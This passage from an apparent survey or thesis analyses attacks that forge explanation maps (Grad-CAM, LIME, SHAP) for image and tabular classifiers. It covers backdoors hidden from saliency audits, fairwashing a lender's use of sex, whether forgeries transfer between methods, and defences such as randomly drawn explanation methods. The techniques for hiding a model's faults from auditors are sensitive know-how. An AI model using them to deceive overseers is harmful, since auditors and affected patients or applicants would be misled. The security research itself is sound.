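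The last column of the table supports this. The other networks had the same architecture and equally poisoned data, and the trigger worked on at least 99.8 per cent of the images. However, the forged maps did not carry over to these networks, and the errors were close to those of the undisguised backdoor. (Noppel's text describes the errors as decreasing, but his table shows them rising.) The adversary in this experiment knew the explanation method perfectly and failed because it did not have the right weights. Noppel did not test an adversary that has the right weights but prepares for the wrong method.

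An adversary can also get around the restriction by computing the perturbation before inference. For example, a malware author writes the program that the detector will later examine. If they have the detector and know the explanation method at the same time, they can perturb the program then and keep the resulting file. The restriction therefore stops the composite attack only if the adversary gets the model, the method or the input too late to do this.

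Other attacks on individual inputs work without access to the model's weights or knowledge of the explanation method, provided that the system returns its explanations. In *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025), the adversary submits an image, such as a photograph of a dog, and notes the second most likely class, such as cat. The adversary then picks a cat photograph that the model classifies with high confidence, obtains its explanation, and faintly blends the most relevant pixels into the dog photograph. The attack takes one step and requires only the model's predictions and explanation maps.

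Pesce and colleagues tested this on two public image networks with gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP. The attack changed the maps more than random noise of comparable strength did. It is meant to change the map as much as possible while keeping the predicted class, so it would need adapting to hide a trigger. An adversary can use it without knowing the explanation method's name. To stop such an adversary, a hospital would have to keep outsiders from seeing the maps themselves.

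### An assumption that threat models leave implicit

No threat model for the trigger-based attacks on saliency maps described above states that the adversary doesn't know the explanation method used at inference. The threat model in *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System* covers the training data, the poisoned data and the published network, but doesn't mention what the adversary knows about the user's explanation method. The algorithm trains against "the specified interpretation system", so the method must be chosen before training. In the threat model for their 2022 preprint, Noppel and colleagues assume control over training and also don't mention the explanation method.

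The common vocabulary makes it easy to overlook the question of whether the adversary must know the explanation method. Kadir and colleagues describe these attacks as white-box, a term that usually refers to knowledge of the model. The table of attacks in Baniecki and Biecek's survey lists the explanation methods each attack targets, but not whether, or when, the adversary had to know them.

Noppel comes closest to stating the assumption. In discussing defences, he writes that an attacker "can never know which explanation method is applied for analysis", and he doubts that anyone could optimise for all possibilities. He also notes that a defender may pick one or several methods, perhaps at random, so the adversary must anticipate the choice. Both remarks describe a late choice. His dissertation's experiments, however, assume training-only knowledge or a shortlist, because each manipulated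 model is tested with at least one method that the adversary prepared for. Their success rates therefore don't measure how well an attack works when the adversary guessed wrong.

Noppel's test of SmoothGrad falls between the cases of unknown settings and a late choice of method, because SmoothGrad can be seen either as gradient saliency with noise or as a separate method. Applying SmoothGrad to a model prepared for plain gradient saliency raised the map error of a dual attack by 0.112. When he included SmoothGrad in the training objective, the error was 0.011. Using SmoothGrad therefore gave some protection, but only when the adversary had not anticipated it.

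### Secrecy and random choice

Security engineers use Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the adversary knows everything about it except the key. A hospital that always uses Grad-CAM and relies on not telling the supplier violates this rule. The supplier could find out from a conference talk or a former employee.

The objection about secrecy applies if the hospital always uses the same method, but not if it makes a truly random choice after the model is delivered. For example, the hospital could publish a list of ten methods and announce that it will draw one once it has the model. The supplier would then know the whole procedure, and only the result of the draw would be secret, like a cryptographic key.

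A secret choice among ten equally likely explanation methods is equivalent to a key of about 3.3 bits, whereas modern encryption keys usually have at least 128. The short key is less of a problem here than in encryption because the supplier gets only one guess, which is already built into the weights. A supplier who prepared for three of the ten methods escapes a single check with a probability of 0.3. If the hospital draws a new method for each of three triggered scans, the probability of escaping all three checks falls to 0.3³, or about 0.03. These figures assume that the forgery fails on every unprepared method, which is often but not always true, and that the auditor recognises a failed forgery.

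To defend against a supplier's trigger, the hospital must also make the draw after it receives the weights. To defend against the composite attack, it must make the draw after it receives the input, because the adversary can compute a new perturbation as soon as they know the result. If the supplier regularly updates the model, each update gives the supplier another guess, and the hospital would need to draw again.

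Between draws, the hospital has to keep the selected method secret, which is difficult. A Grad-CAM map is a smooth patch, while a gradient map is a scatter of points, so one printed report could reveal the method. Oksuz and colleagues count such leaks among five ways adversaries obtain explanations. In these cases, a patient or client receives a legitimate report, and the adversary later obtains it through sharing, interception or theft.

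### How easily an adversary could guess

Choosing the explanation method only at inference time offers little protection if clients nearly always choose the same few methods. Noppel gives Google Scholar citation counts for four well-known methods, as of February 2026.

| Method | Citations of the original paper |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 36,871 |
| LIME | 30,255 |
| Gradient saliency | 10,879 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 6,468 |

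Grad-CAM and LIME account for about four fifths of the citations in this list. Researchers who attack explanations make similar choices. Noppel compares four publications on explanation-aware backdoors up to 2023, including his own, and all four target Grad-CAM.

These citation counts are evidence about research. Many papers cite a method without using it, older papers have had more time to collect citations, and the list omits SHAP. Noppel claims only that the methods he studied are widely used "at least in research", and says it is hard to determine which is most relevant because performance and users' needs differ between applications. A survey of which explanation methods hospitals, banks and auditors use would be much better evidence.

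Besides citation counts, the supplier can use its knowledge of the model and data to narrow down the likely explanation methods. Grad-CAM works only on networks that begin with convolutional layers, and the supplier may have chosen the architecture. A supplier who sells only access to a web service can rule out every white-box method. Methods that rely on the spatial layout of an image are unsuitable for tabular data. Software libraries narrow the choice further. Pesce and colleagues took all three of their methods from one public package, Captum, whose documentation a supplier can also read.

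Variants and settings make it harder for the adversary to guess which explanation the client will use. Noppel names six further relatives of Grad-CAM, including Grad-CAM++ and ScoreCAM, and each can be applied to several layers. This variety protects the client only if a forgery prepared for Grad-CAM fails on its relatives.

An adversary could therefore prepare for two or three popular methods and have a good chance of including the one a typical client uses. If the client instead draws at random from a varied list, popularity no longer helps the adversary guess. Not knowing the method then does restrict the adversary, but this restriction comes from the client's procedure, so a threat model that relies on it should specify when the client chooses and from which list.

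## Whether a manipulation carries over to other explanation methods

If the hospital uses an explanation method that the supplier did not train against, the forged map appears only if the manipulation transfers, meaning that it also affects methods not used in the training. The joint attack on Grad-CAM, SimpleGrad and VisualBackProp was trained against all three, so its success on them is not transfer and does not show whether it would work on a fourth.

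A manipulation may make an explanation method the adversary did not train against show what the adversary wanted, or it may only change that method's map. Suppose the supplier trained the X-ray classifier so that Grad-CAM shows a bright oval over the lungs, and the hospital uses relevance propagation instead. If the oval appears there too, the forgery has fully transferred. If the map shows only speckles, the radiologist no longer has an accurate map, but the adversary has not gained a convincing false one, and the speckles may make her suspicious. A change in the right direction is enough for a bank that hides its use of a customer's sex, because it needs only a low score for that column, whereas a dual attack needs the map to show a believable false reason.

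### Transfer between saliency methods

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 networks that had been trained on ImageNet. Without using a trigger, they added a term to the training loss that targeted explanations from either relevance propagation or Grad-CAM, then examined each network with both methods and with gradient saliency. They computed all three kinds of map at a late layer, which probably makes the maps more alike than they would be at the pixel level.

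The experiments tested three versions of the attack. The first has a set target, which is to make the map highlight the border of the image. The other two require only that the map change. One lowers the scores of the places that originally scored highest, and the other moves the map's centre of mass. The success rate is the percentage of 10,000 validation images whose maps pass a threshold set for each version. Each cell below gives the rates for VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121.

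| Prepared for | Version | Relevance propagation | Grad-CAM | Gradient saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | Border highlighted | 88 / 83 / 27 | 1 / 42 / 36 | 67 / 81 / 88 |
| Relevance propagation | Top scores lowered | 96 / 62 / 54 | 32 / 46 / 62 | 10 / 19 / 67 |
| Relevance propagation | Centre moved | 100 / 63 / 52 | 50 / 66 / 67 | 15 / 50 / 29 |
| Grad-CAM | Border highlighted | 6 / 1 / 0 | 89 / 97 / 82 | 0 / 0 / 92 |
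| Grad-CAM | Top scores lowered | 31 / 5 / 2 | 96 / 100 / 98 | 0 / 0 / 4 |
| Grad-CAM | Centre moved | 66 / 1 / 22 | 81 / 67 / 73 | 0 / 0 / 29 |

Manipulations targeting relevance propagation carried over to other explanation methods much better than those targeting Grad-CAM. For networks manipulated to target relevance propagation, the median success rate was 63 per cent on relevance propagation itself, 46 per cent on Grad-CAM and 50 per cent on gradient saliency. For networks manipulated to target Grad-CAM, it was 89 per cent on Grad-CAM itself, 5 per cent on relevance propagation and 0.2 per cent on gradient saliency.

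Heo and colleagues do not explain this asymmetry. One possible reason is that Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map. Many gradient patterns have the same average, so a network can learn to produce a false Grad-CAM map while the finer pattern stays mostly the same. An attack that changes the finer pattern usually changes the average too.

Some of the high success rates may not reflect transfer. On DenseNet121, the border attack prepared for relevance propagation succeeded on 27 per cent of relevance propagation maps but on 88 per cent of gradient maps. When an attack succeeds much more often on a method it wasn't prepared for, the most likely cause is a lenient success threshold, which many maps from the untouched network might also pass. The comparison includes no rates for the untouched networks.

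In a more ambitious attack, the researchers tried to swap the maps for two objects, so that the map for "African elephant" would highlight a fire engine in the same picture. They tested it on 200 composite images. On VGG19, an attack targeting relevance propagation swapped about 95 per cent of the relevance maps and 96.5 per cent of the Grad-CAM maps. On ResNet50, it swapped about a third of the relevance maps and between 75 and 91 per cent of the Grad-CAM maps. Attacks targeting Grad-CAM never swapped more than 1 per cent of the relevance maps. On DenseNet121, the attack failed almost entirely. An adversary can therefore produce a chosen map in a method the attack did not target, but success depends heavily on the network.

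The manipulation lowered accuracy by at most 3.1 percentage points. For one of the networks, Heo and colleagues also checked whether the new maps reflected what the network relied on. They disturbed image regions in the order of importance given by the original map and by the forged one. The forged map was unfaithful, because the manipulated network still depended on the regions that the original map ranked highest, while those that the forged map ranked highest mattered less than randomly chosen ones.

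Noppel measured transfer on the small CIFAR-10 network described earlier, using backdoors that forge the map only when a trigger is present. The table gives the error between the resulting map and the adversary's target, where 0 means identical and about 2 means unrelated.

| Model prepared for | Gradient saliency | Grad-CAM | Relevance-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.12 | 1.52 | 1.61 |
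| Grad-CAM | 2.32 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Relevance-CAM | 2.31 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| All three | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Forgeries carried over between Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM, with errors that correspond to correlations of roughly 0.8 and 0.7 with the target. If fine-tuning puts the target shape into the feature maps that both methods share, the shape will probably show up under either method's weighting. Almost nothing of the target carried over between these two methods and gradient saliency. Structural dissimilarity for those pairs was between 0.51 and 0.53, where 0.5 means no common structure.

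The last row of the table shows coverage, not transfer, because the adversary included all three methods in the loss.

Noppel's errors measure only distance from the target. A Grad-CAM error of 1.52 on a model manipulated for gradient saliency means the target shape is mostly absent, but Grad-CAM could have produced the clean model's map or a different one. The transfer test also doesn't measure how much the map overlaps the trigger, which an auditor would most want to know, because a map that doesn't match the target can still fail to reveal the trigger.

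Noppel's manipulation carried over almost completely to SmoothGrad. The extra error of 0.112 reported above was added to an error of only about 0.03, so the forged map was still very close to the target. Heo and colleagues had much more trouble, losing about 10 per cent of top-five accuracy (the share of images whose true class is among the network's five best guesses) on VGG19 before SmoothGrad's maps looked forged. They had to change the maps of ordinary photographs from a thousand classes, whereas Noppel's network had to respond only to a high-contrast square, which probably remains recognisable in most of SmoothGrad's noisy copies.

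### Why one manipulation can affect several methods

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) traces the problem to the shape of the data. An image of 28×28 pixels has 784 values, but around any one image, real images vary in far fewer than 784 directions. Training determines how the model behaves along those directions but barely constrains its behaviour in the others. Many explanation methods mainly reflect the model's behaviour in these less constrained directions.

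For example, suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the data and have a mean of 0. The models x₁, x₂ and 100·x₁ − 99·x₂ then make the same prediction for every real record, so no test of their predictions on real records can distinguish them. At the record x₁ = x₂ = 1, all three predict 1, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (100, −99).

SHAP's answer depends on how it fills in a hidden feature. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two common ways. The interventional version draws the hidden feature from the reference data regardless of the known one. For a linear model, a feature's score is then its weight times its distance from the mean, which gives the same three pairs as the gradient. The conditional version draws only values that fit the known feature. Once x₁ = 1 is known, x₂ must also be 1, so the prediction rises from 0 to 1 as soon as either feature becomes known.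 Whichever feature comes first gets the full credit of 1, and the other gets nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives

½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = 0.5

for each feature, in all three models. Replacing x₁ with 100·x₁ − 99·x₂ thus deceives gradient saliency and interventional SHAP together and leaves conditional SHAP unchanged.

A manipulation can, though, change gradients while barely affecting interventional SHAP, or the reverse. Two further models, which also predict x₁ on all real records, show this. One adds a tiny, rapid ripple that vanishes when the features are equal, which changes the gradients but barely changes the SHAP values. The other equals x₁ when the two features differ by less than 0.01 and x₂ otherwise, which changes the SHAP values but not the gradients on real records.

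| Model | Gradient at (1, 1) | Interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| x₂ | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 100·x₁ − 99·x₂ | (100, −99) | (100, −99) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| x₁ + 0.001·sin(100,000·(x₁ − x₂)) | (101, −100) | about (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| x₁ near the data, x₂ elsewhere | (1, 0) | about (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The ripple never changes the output by more than 0.001, so it barely affects SHAP, which compares outputs, but its slope dominates the gradient. In the last model, the slope at a real record gives an accurate explanation, but SHAP is misled because it evaluates the model on records in which the features differ, where the model uses x₂. All these manipulations work because the training data don't constrain how the model behaves away from real records. Gradient methods depend on the slopes right beside a real record, while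 LIME and interventional SHAP depend on the outputs further away, so an adversary can manipulate one kind of method without affecting the other.

Conditional SHAP resists the manipulation only because its scores depend solely on the model's predictions on real data. For the same reason, it cannot show which of two equal features a model uses. If x₁ were an applicant's sex and x₂ a perfect proxy for it, the method would give sex half the credit even if the model never used x₁.

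Anders and colleagues prove a general version of the argument. For any classifier and any target map with scores between −0.5 and 0.5, there is another classifier that gives the same outputs on all the data and whose gradient map has a mean squared error of at most d/D from the target. D is the number of input values, and d is the number of directions in which the data vary. For 784-pixel pictures of clothing, they approximated the data around each image with 30 directions, which gives a bound of 30/784, or about 0.04. The bound is less informative for maps with few bright pixels, because even a blank map satisfies it when the target scores 0.5 on 100 pixels and 0 on the rest.

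The theorem covers gradient saliency, gradient × input (which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value) and one form of relevance propagation, but it constructs a separate model for each. So it does not prove that one model can show the same false map under all three. If the gradient map matches the target r exactly, the gradient × input map also changes, but it shows r multiplied by the image, which resembles r only where the image has large values.

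Anders and colleagues trained image networks to produce explanation maps showing the number 42. The maps reached a structural similarity to the target of about 0.8, where 1 is identical. In their printed examples, a single manipulated network produces the 42 under gradient saliency, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, and they conclude that the manipulation generalises across these methods. However, their accuracy tables list a separate manipulated network for each method, so it is unclear how many of the similarity scores measure transfer between methods.

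They also give a credit example that resembles the two-feature case. A bank's model puts a weight of 0.9 on sex and 0.1 on income. The bank adds a column for tax, which is always 0.4 times income, and then adds 1,000 · (0.4 · income − tax) to the model's score. That term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes, but the weights are now 0.9 for sex, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax. Any method that scales its scores to a fixed total makes sex look negligible, although its weight has not changed.

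Such an extreme model is brittle. With income scaled to between 0 and 1, a rise of 0.01 without a matching change in the tax column moves the score by 4, enough to reverse most decisions. Rounding errors in real records could therefore expose the manipulation. An adversary who wants it to survive ordinary noise has to use smaller weights, which give less control over the explanation.

### Methods that only query the model

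Most of the altered copies that LIME and KernelSHAP submit to a model look unlike real records. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models much like the last one in the table above. A detector sends records it classifies as real to a classifier that uses only race, and those it classifies as altered copies to a harmless classifier that uses an irrelevant feature.

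One of their datasets, COMPAS, covers 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. When the researchers trained the detector on LIME's altered copies, LIME ranked the irrelevant feature first for every held-out defendant. When they trained it on SHAP's copies, the attack removed race from first place for 84 per cent of held-out defendants. This fell to 67 per cent when the harmless classifier used two irrelevant features instead of one, because SHAP's scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, a constraint that tends to spread credit over several features.

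Slack and colleagues then tested models built to fool one explanation method against the other. Models built against LIME were ineffective against SHAP, while those built against SHAP had varying success against LIME. They describe these results for COMPAS but give no rates.

The difference probably comes from how each method alters records. In these experiments, LIME added random noise to every column, so a column that contains only 0 and 1 in real records might contain 0.37, which a detector can easily spot. SHAP kept some of a defendant's columns and filled the others from typical background records, which produces much more ordinary values. A detector trained to spot noise would mistake many of these copies for real records and send them to the racist classifier, and SHAP would then reveal the use of race.

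Changing a method's settings protected against manipulation far less than changing the method did. The attack on LIME worked equally well when the researchers varied the kernel width, which sets how strongly LIME favours copies close to the original, from a fifth of the default to slightly above it. They prepared the attack on SHAP for background data summarised in 10 clusters, and it worked equally well with 5 or 15. An adversary who knows the method but not its settings may therefore be almost as effective, at least on a small table of data.

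The 2024 attack by Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger uses a different freedom, which Noppel describes in his dissertation. The adversary can change a classifier's probabilities without changing its decisions. Users usually judge a classifier by its decisions, but LIME fits its linear model to the probabilities. Suppose the X-ray classifier gives "pneumonia" a probability of 0.9. In an unmanipulated model, hiding the lettering in the corner lowers this to 0.6, and hiding the lower lung leaves it at 0.9. The adversary trains a model in which hiding the lung lowers it to 0.6 and hiding the lettering leaves it at 0.9. The diagnosis is "pneumonia" in every case, but LIME now attributes it to the lung.

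The researchers demonstrated the attack on photographs and on COMPAS. They used it to suppress relevant features in general, to hide a sensitive feature, and to move relevance away from a trigger to the opposite corner of the image. The attack also worked on RISE, a black-box method that hides random parts of an image and averages the masks, weighted by the classifier's outputs, but only after slight adaptations. Noppel does not say whether a model prepared for LIME also fooled SHAP, so the summary does not settle whether the attack transfers between those two methods, where Slack and colleagues found no transfer.

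### One penalty and six methods

The broadest transfer appears in a study of tabular data. Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, retrained small neural networks with the loss

L + (α/n) · Σ |∂L/∂xᵢⱼ|

where L is the ordinary loss, n the number of records, α a weight, and xᵢⱼ the value of the sensitive feature j in record i. The penalty makes the loss insensitive to small changes in that feature and uses no explanation method beyond the gradient. The researchers then ranked the features with six methods. The table shows results for sex in a dataset on adults' incomes, averaged over ten networks. Rank 0 is the most important and rank 13 the least.

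| Method | Mean rank of sex, before | Mean rank, after | Records with sex in the top five, before | Records, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 6.6 | 12.6 | 1,985 | 0.1 |
| Gradient × input | 4.3 | 11.5 | 4,485 | 3.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3.9 | 11.4 | 4,511 | 5.3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 5.6 | 12.6 | 2,904 | 0.0 |
| SHAP | 4.5 | 12.0 | 3,821 | 0.1 |
| LIME | 4.4 | 10.6 | 4,029 | 28.6 |

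These figures are for the training data, but the attack also worked on records kept out of training. The methods are more alike than the list suggests, because five of the six work from gradients. The "SHAP" in this test is Expected Gradients, an approximation that averages gradients over many reference records, and guided backpropagation is a variant of gradient saliency. A feature whose gradient is close to zero nearly everywhere therefore scores close to zero under all five. Only the LIME result shows whether the effect extends to a method that compares outputs.

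The manipulation carried over to LIME, most likely because the network really had stopped using the column. LIME changes the feature by more than a tiny amount, so if the feature's LIME score also collapses, the network's output probably depends very little on the feature over the range that LIME tried. In that case the new explanations are faithful, and they mislead only a reader who takes "the model does not use sex" to mean "the model treats women and men equally". Dimanov and colleagues stress this difference, and construct a model that ignores age completely but still rejects the one deserving young applicant while accepting every deserving older one. Across four datasets, the penalty had no consistent effect on six measures of unfairness.

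A real change in what the model uses should show up in every reasonably faithful explanation method, including future ones. Fairwashing by penalising a column makes such a change, because the model stops using that column and relies on others that carry the same information. It is therefore much less sensitive to the client's choice of method than a forged saliency map is.

### Shared weaknesses and missing comparisons

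These experiments suggest that a manipulation carries over mostly between methods that compute their scores from the same quantities. Methods that weight feature maps, such as Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM, share one weakness, while gradient saliency shares another with methods that average or multiply input gradients. LIME and SHAP can both be manipulated through the altered copies of the input they use, but their copies differ, so a manipulation that works on one may not work on the other.

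Transfer between methods changes the supplier's odds when the hospital draws a method at random. Suppose four of the hospital's ten methods, including Grad-CAM, weight feature maps. A supplier who prepared only for Grad-CAM would escape a single check with a probability of 0.1 if nothing transferred, but 0.4 if the forgery carried over to all four. Adding more methods like Grad-CAM therefore doesn't make the supplier's task much harder. A supplier who cannot find out which method the hospital will use gains more by preparing for one method from each family than by relying on transfer between families.

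Evidence is most limited on whether manipulations carry over between the methods that differ most. None of these experiments tests whether manipulating an image network's Grad-CAM or gradient maps also changes its LIME or KernelSHAP explanations, or the reverse. The ripple model shows that such a manipulation could completely fail to carry over, but a trained network might behave differently from this constructed one. Conditional SHAP, which should resist manipulation by design, was not tested either.

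For a backdoor, the most informative comparison would take an explanation-preserving attack designed for one explanation method and measure how much of the trigger every other method highlights. The same measurement on an ordinary backdoor would serve as the baseline.

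## What outsourced training gives the adversary

A client can outsource training by buying labelled scans, renting computing time or ordering a finished classifier. These arrangements give outsiders very different powers, and few provide both the means and a reason to forge explanations.

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, distinguish three training scenarios. In two of them, the client uses collected data to train a model from scratch or to fine-tune a downloaded one, and the adversary can tamper only with the data. In the third, outsourcing, the client sends a third party the training data and a description of the model, including its architecture and when to stop training, and gets back a trained model. The client accepts the model if it is accurate enough on test data that the trainer never saw.

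Real arrangements vary more than this. The table lists six, with the "outsider" as the possible adversary.

| Arrangement | Samples | Loss | Weights and architecture | Who chooses and runs the explanation method | Closest published attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought or crowdsourced data | Outsider, for the share it supplies | Client | Client | Client | Zhang and colleagues on one saliency map; Artelt and colleagues on counterfactuals |
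| Labelling service | Inputs from the client, labels from the outsider | Client | Client | Client | Foerster and colleagues, if the service writes rationales |
| Federated learning | Each participant, for its own records | Each participant, for its own training | Coordinator sets the architecture and combines the participants' weights | Depends on the system; participants may report explanations | Attribution poisoning |
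| Cloud service running the client's code | Client, unless the operator tampers | Client, unless the operator tampers | Client, unless the operator tampers | Client, perhaps with the platform's tool | Attacks with an explanation term, if the operator alters the code |
| Contractor who delivers a finished model | Client or contractor | Contractor | Contractor, though the contract may fix the architecture | Client, unless the contractor supplies the explanations | Attacks with an explanation term |
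| Pretrained model that the client fine-tunes | Publisher at first, then client | Publisher at first, then client | Publisher sets the architecture and starting weights, client the final weights | Client | Attacks with an explanation term, if they survive fine-tuning |

A company that sells a whole dataset has much more influence than a clinic that contributes a few scans. It could plant the X-ray backdoor of Nwadike and colleagues, which needs more poisoned scans than a clinic could supply. The seller still can't choose the loss function, so it has the same difficulty prescribing a saliency map as the clinic does.

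A labelling service usually controls even less, because the client supplies the inputs. Cinà and colleagues mention security software developers who get malware labels from VirusTotal, an outside vendor. Such a vendor could flip the labels of programs near the decision boundary. This might shift counterfactual explanations, although Artelt and colleagues shifted them by adding records instead. A labelling service gains more control if the client also pays it to outline the relevant part of each medical scan or write a rationale for each diagnosis, because it can then put false explanations into the training data.

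A cloud operator that runs the client's code formally has no say in the training, but the data, code and weights are all on its machines. It could add an explanation term to the client's loss function or replace the finished weights. The unstable data-only backdoor in the 2024 master's thesis depended on the graphics card and the order of the batches, and a cloud operator could know both. But an operator with that much access could more easily change the loss.

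The contractor best matches the attacks with an explanation term. Cinà and colleagues add that someone who intercepts the model between the trainer and the client could also tamper with it.

The publisher of a pretrained model has the same freedom until the client starts fine-tuning. In the fine-tuning scenario of Cinà and colleagues, the new data are poisoned and the publisher plays no part. Fang and Choromanska, like Noppel and colleagues, report success rates for networks as the adversary left them, before any further training by a client. A client who retrains only the last layer keeps the publisher's feature maps, so a forgery built into those maps could well survive under Grad-CAM. Retraining every layer makes the forgery less likely to survive, but how much less likely has to be tested by experiment.

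### Participants who report false explanations

In ordinary federated learning, a malicious participant could add an explanation term to its own loss, but the server would then average the participant's weights with everyone else's, which dilutes the manipulation. The published attacks that use such a term assume an adversary who sets all the weights.

The system in *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* is easier to attack because participants report explanations directly. Each participant trains a small second model to imitate the shared classifier and uses it to score how much each pixel matters for each class. For images of 784 pixels, each participant sends the server the 128 highest scores per class, with a little noise added. The server sends back the median score for each pixel, and the participants adjust their small models towards these medians.

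These adjustments never reach the classifier, so a participant who reports false scores can change the explanations without changing any prediction, and no accuracy test would reveal it. This prediction-preserving attack needs no second derivatives and no trigger. Under the threat model, malicious participants also know the explanation method and the server's rule for combining reports.

Taking the median of the hospitals' scores limits how far a few malicious hospitals can shift the result. Suppose eight hospitals score a pixel at 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.08. The mean and the median are both 0.045. If the three hospitals with the lowest scores report 1.0 instead, the mean jumps to 0.41 but the median rises only to 0.075. But even this small rise could move a pixel into the top 128, because the ranking depends on small differences.

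The researchers tested the attack on handwritten digits with eight participants and counted how many of the top 128 pixels changed. They compared their system with four others.

| Malicious participants (%) | Pixels changed, proposed system | Pixels changed, other systems |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1–2 |
| 20 | 2 | 49 |
| 30 | 27 | 49 |
| 40 | 49 | 49 |

The proposed system resists a few malicious participants well, but it has no advantage over the other systems when 40 per cent of participants are malicious. The paper's headline comparison obscures this. Its figures, a change of 12 per cent for the proposed system and 23 per cent for most of the others, match the averages over all attack strengths, including no attack.

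The figure of 49 pixels may be a ceiling set by the design of the test, because the maps of a comparison system that shares no explanations changed by exactly as many pixels as those of systems that do. The experiment supports the claim that a median helps against a small minority, but it provides little evidence of how far a determined minority could distort a medical classifier's explanations.

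### When forging explanations in training pays

Suppose a supplier has a fault or a backdoor to hide. Adding an explanation term to the loss is worth the trouble only if

q · r · s · V > C

where q is the probability that somebody runs an explanation method on the revealing inputs, r the probability that an honest map would make them reject the model, s the probability that the forged map prevents this, V what the supplier loses if they reject it, and C the cost of the forgery, including any loss of accuracy. With q = 0.5, r = 0.4 and s = 0.8, the forgery is worth 16 per cent of V.

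If the client never looks at explanations, q is zero. This is true in the outsourcing scenario of Cinà and colleagues, where the client tests only accuracy. An adversary who wants to change such a client's predictions needs only an ordinary backdoor and has no reason to manipulate the explanations. If the client looks at the maps but would buy the classifier anyway, r is zero. It can also be small because unmanipulated maps miss the trigger, as Grad-CAM maps usually did for the large corner trigger that Lin and colleagues planted in VGG-16.

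A supplier who produces the explanations can simply falsify them, which is easier than poisoning the training data. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares such a supplier to a bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them that their shoes are wrong. The person turned away can check that they are wearing the shoes he objects to and that they were refused entry, but not whether he admits others wearing the same shoes.

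The attack based on this analogy targets users of an online service. Let C be the classifier that makes the decisions. Each input x consists of legitimate features and forbidden ones, such as sex. The service works in three steps.

1. It computes the real decision, C(x) = y.
2. It finds another classifier C′ that ignores the forbidden features and also gives y for this input.
3. It explains C′ and returns that explanation with y.

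A suitable C′ always exists, because it has to agree with C on only one input. Suppose a bank rejects a woman who earns €30,000, but would have accepted a man with the same income. C′ could be the rule "reject anyone who earns less than €35,000". The bank tells her that her income is too low, which fits both her application and the decision. She would need to see the man's result to find the contradiction. Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that a single explanation from a remote service can never rule out discrimination. Several explanations might contradict each other, but they calculate that a user has a low chance of noticing a contradiction in practice.

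The provider can manipulate explanations without lying. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, list three ways to get a more convenient explanation without changing the model: switch to another method, change the method's settings, or rerun a method that involves chance until it gives a suitable answer. They compare counterfactual methods on one rejected applicant from an Australian credit dataset. DiCE recommended changing only the applicant's other investments, SEDC only the bank account, and a third method changed all 14 columns, including sex. A bank that preferred not to mention sex could report the answer from DiCE.

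Who runs the explanation method therefore matters as much as who trained the model, and they may be different parties. *XposedMIA* (2026), a study of privacy attacks, models commercial platforms such as Amazon's SageMaker Clarify and Google's Vertex AI as services that provide both the model and the explanation tool. A company in that position could falsify the tool's output, but a supplier whose classifier runs on someone else's platform could not.

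Poisoning the explanations is therefore the sensible attack when a supplier controls the training and hands the model over, and someone else runs the explanation method and acts on its output.

### The X-ray supplier

The supplier in the running example meets these conditions if it delivers the weights and the hospital computes Grad-CAM itself. If the supplier's viewing software draws the heatmaps, the supplier can make them show anything.

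The supplier's most plausible motive is to hide a fault, such as the classifier's reliance on the lettering in the corner. If the hospital's acceptance test contains scans with the same lettering, a classifier that uses the lettering scores higher than one that doesn't, so fixing the fault might lose the supplier the contract.

Most trigger-based attacks are badly suited to this purpose because they train the model to keep its original maps on ordinary scans, and those maps show the fault. The supplier needs either a manipulation that works without a trigger, like that of Heo and colleagues, or one that uses the lettering as the trigger, so that the false map appears exactly on the scans where the original map would show the fault. The prediction-preserving attack would suit the second option, although a printed ward label is more varied than the fixed square used in the experiments.

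A supplier has a less obvious motive for planting a backdoor that causes false diagnoses. Somebody would have to place the trigger on a patient's scan and profit from the result, and the supplier would risk its business. An employee who was paid to plant the backdoor or an intruder who replaced the weights is a more believable culprit. Either could have the access that a dual or explanation-preserving attack requires.

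### The malware feed

*XRAND* (Nguyen, Lai et al., 2023) describes a cloud-based malware detector. The operator trains it on programs from its own collection and on programs that users submit. For each query, the service returns a verdict and a SHAP explanation.

The adversary is an ordinary user who wants to change the model's verdict using Severi and colleagues' method. The user adds up the SHAP values from their queries to choose the trigger, then submits harmless programs that contain it.

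Such an adversary might also want to forge explanations if a human analyst reviews the verdicts. Noppel and colleagues' dual attack on Android malware detection forges both, but it requires control of the training, which a user who submits files does not have. The detector's operator has that control but little reason to let malware through. Only an insider or an intruder is likely to have both the access and the motive.

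The malware author may not need to forge an explanation. The trigger consists of features typical of harmless software, so a faithful explanation that lists them will probably look innocent to the analyst. Severi and colleagues did not test this. If it is true, the malware author gets much of the benefit of a dual attack from altered data alone, while the explanation remains correct.

In this example, the honest operator also has a reason to tamper with the explanations. Nguyen and colleagues propose randomly swapping some of the top features with lower-ranked ones before returning the result, to keep users from learning which features matter most.

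### A lender who deceives its auditor

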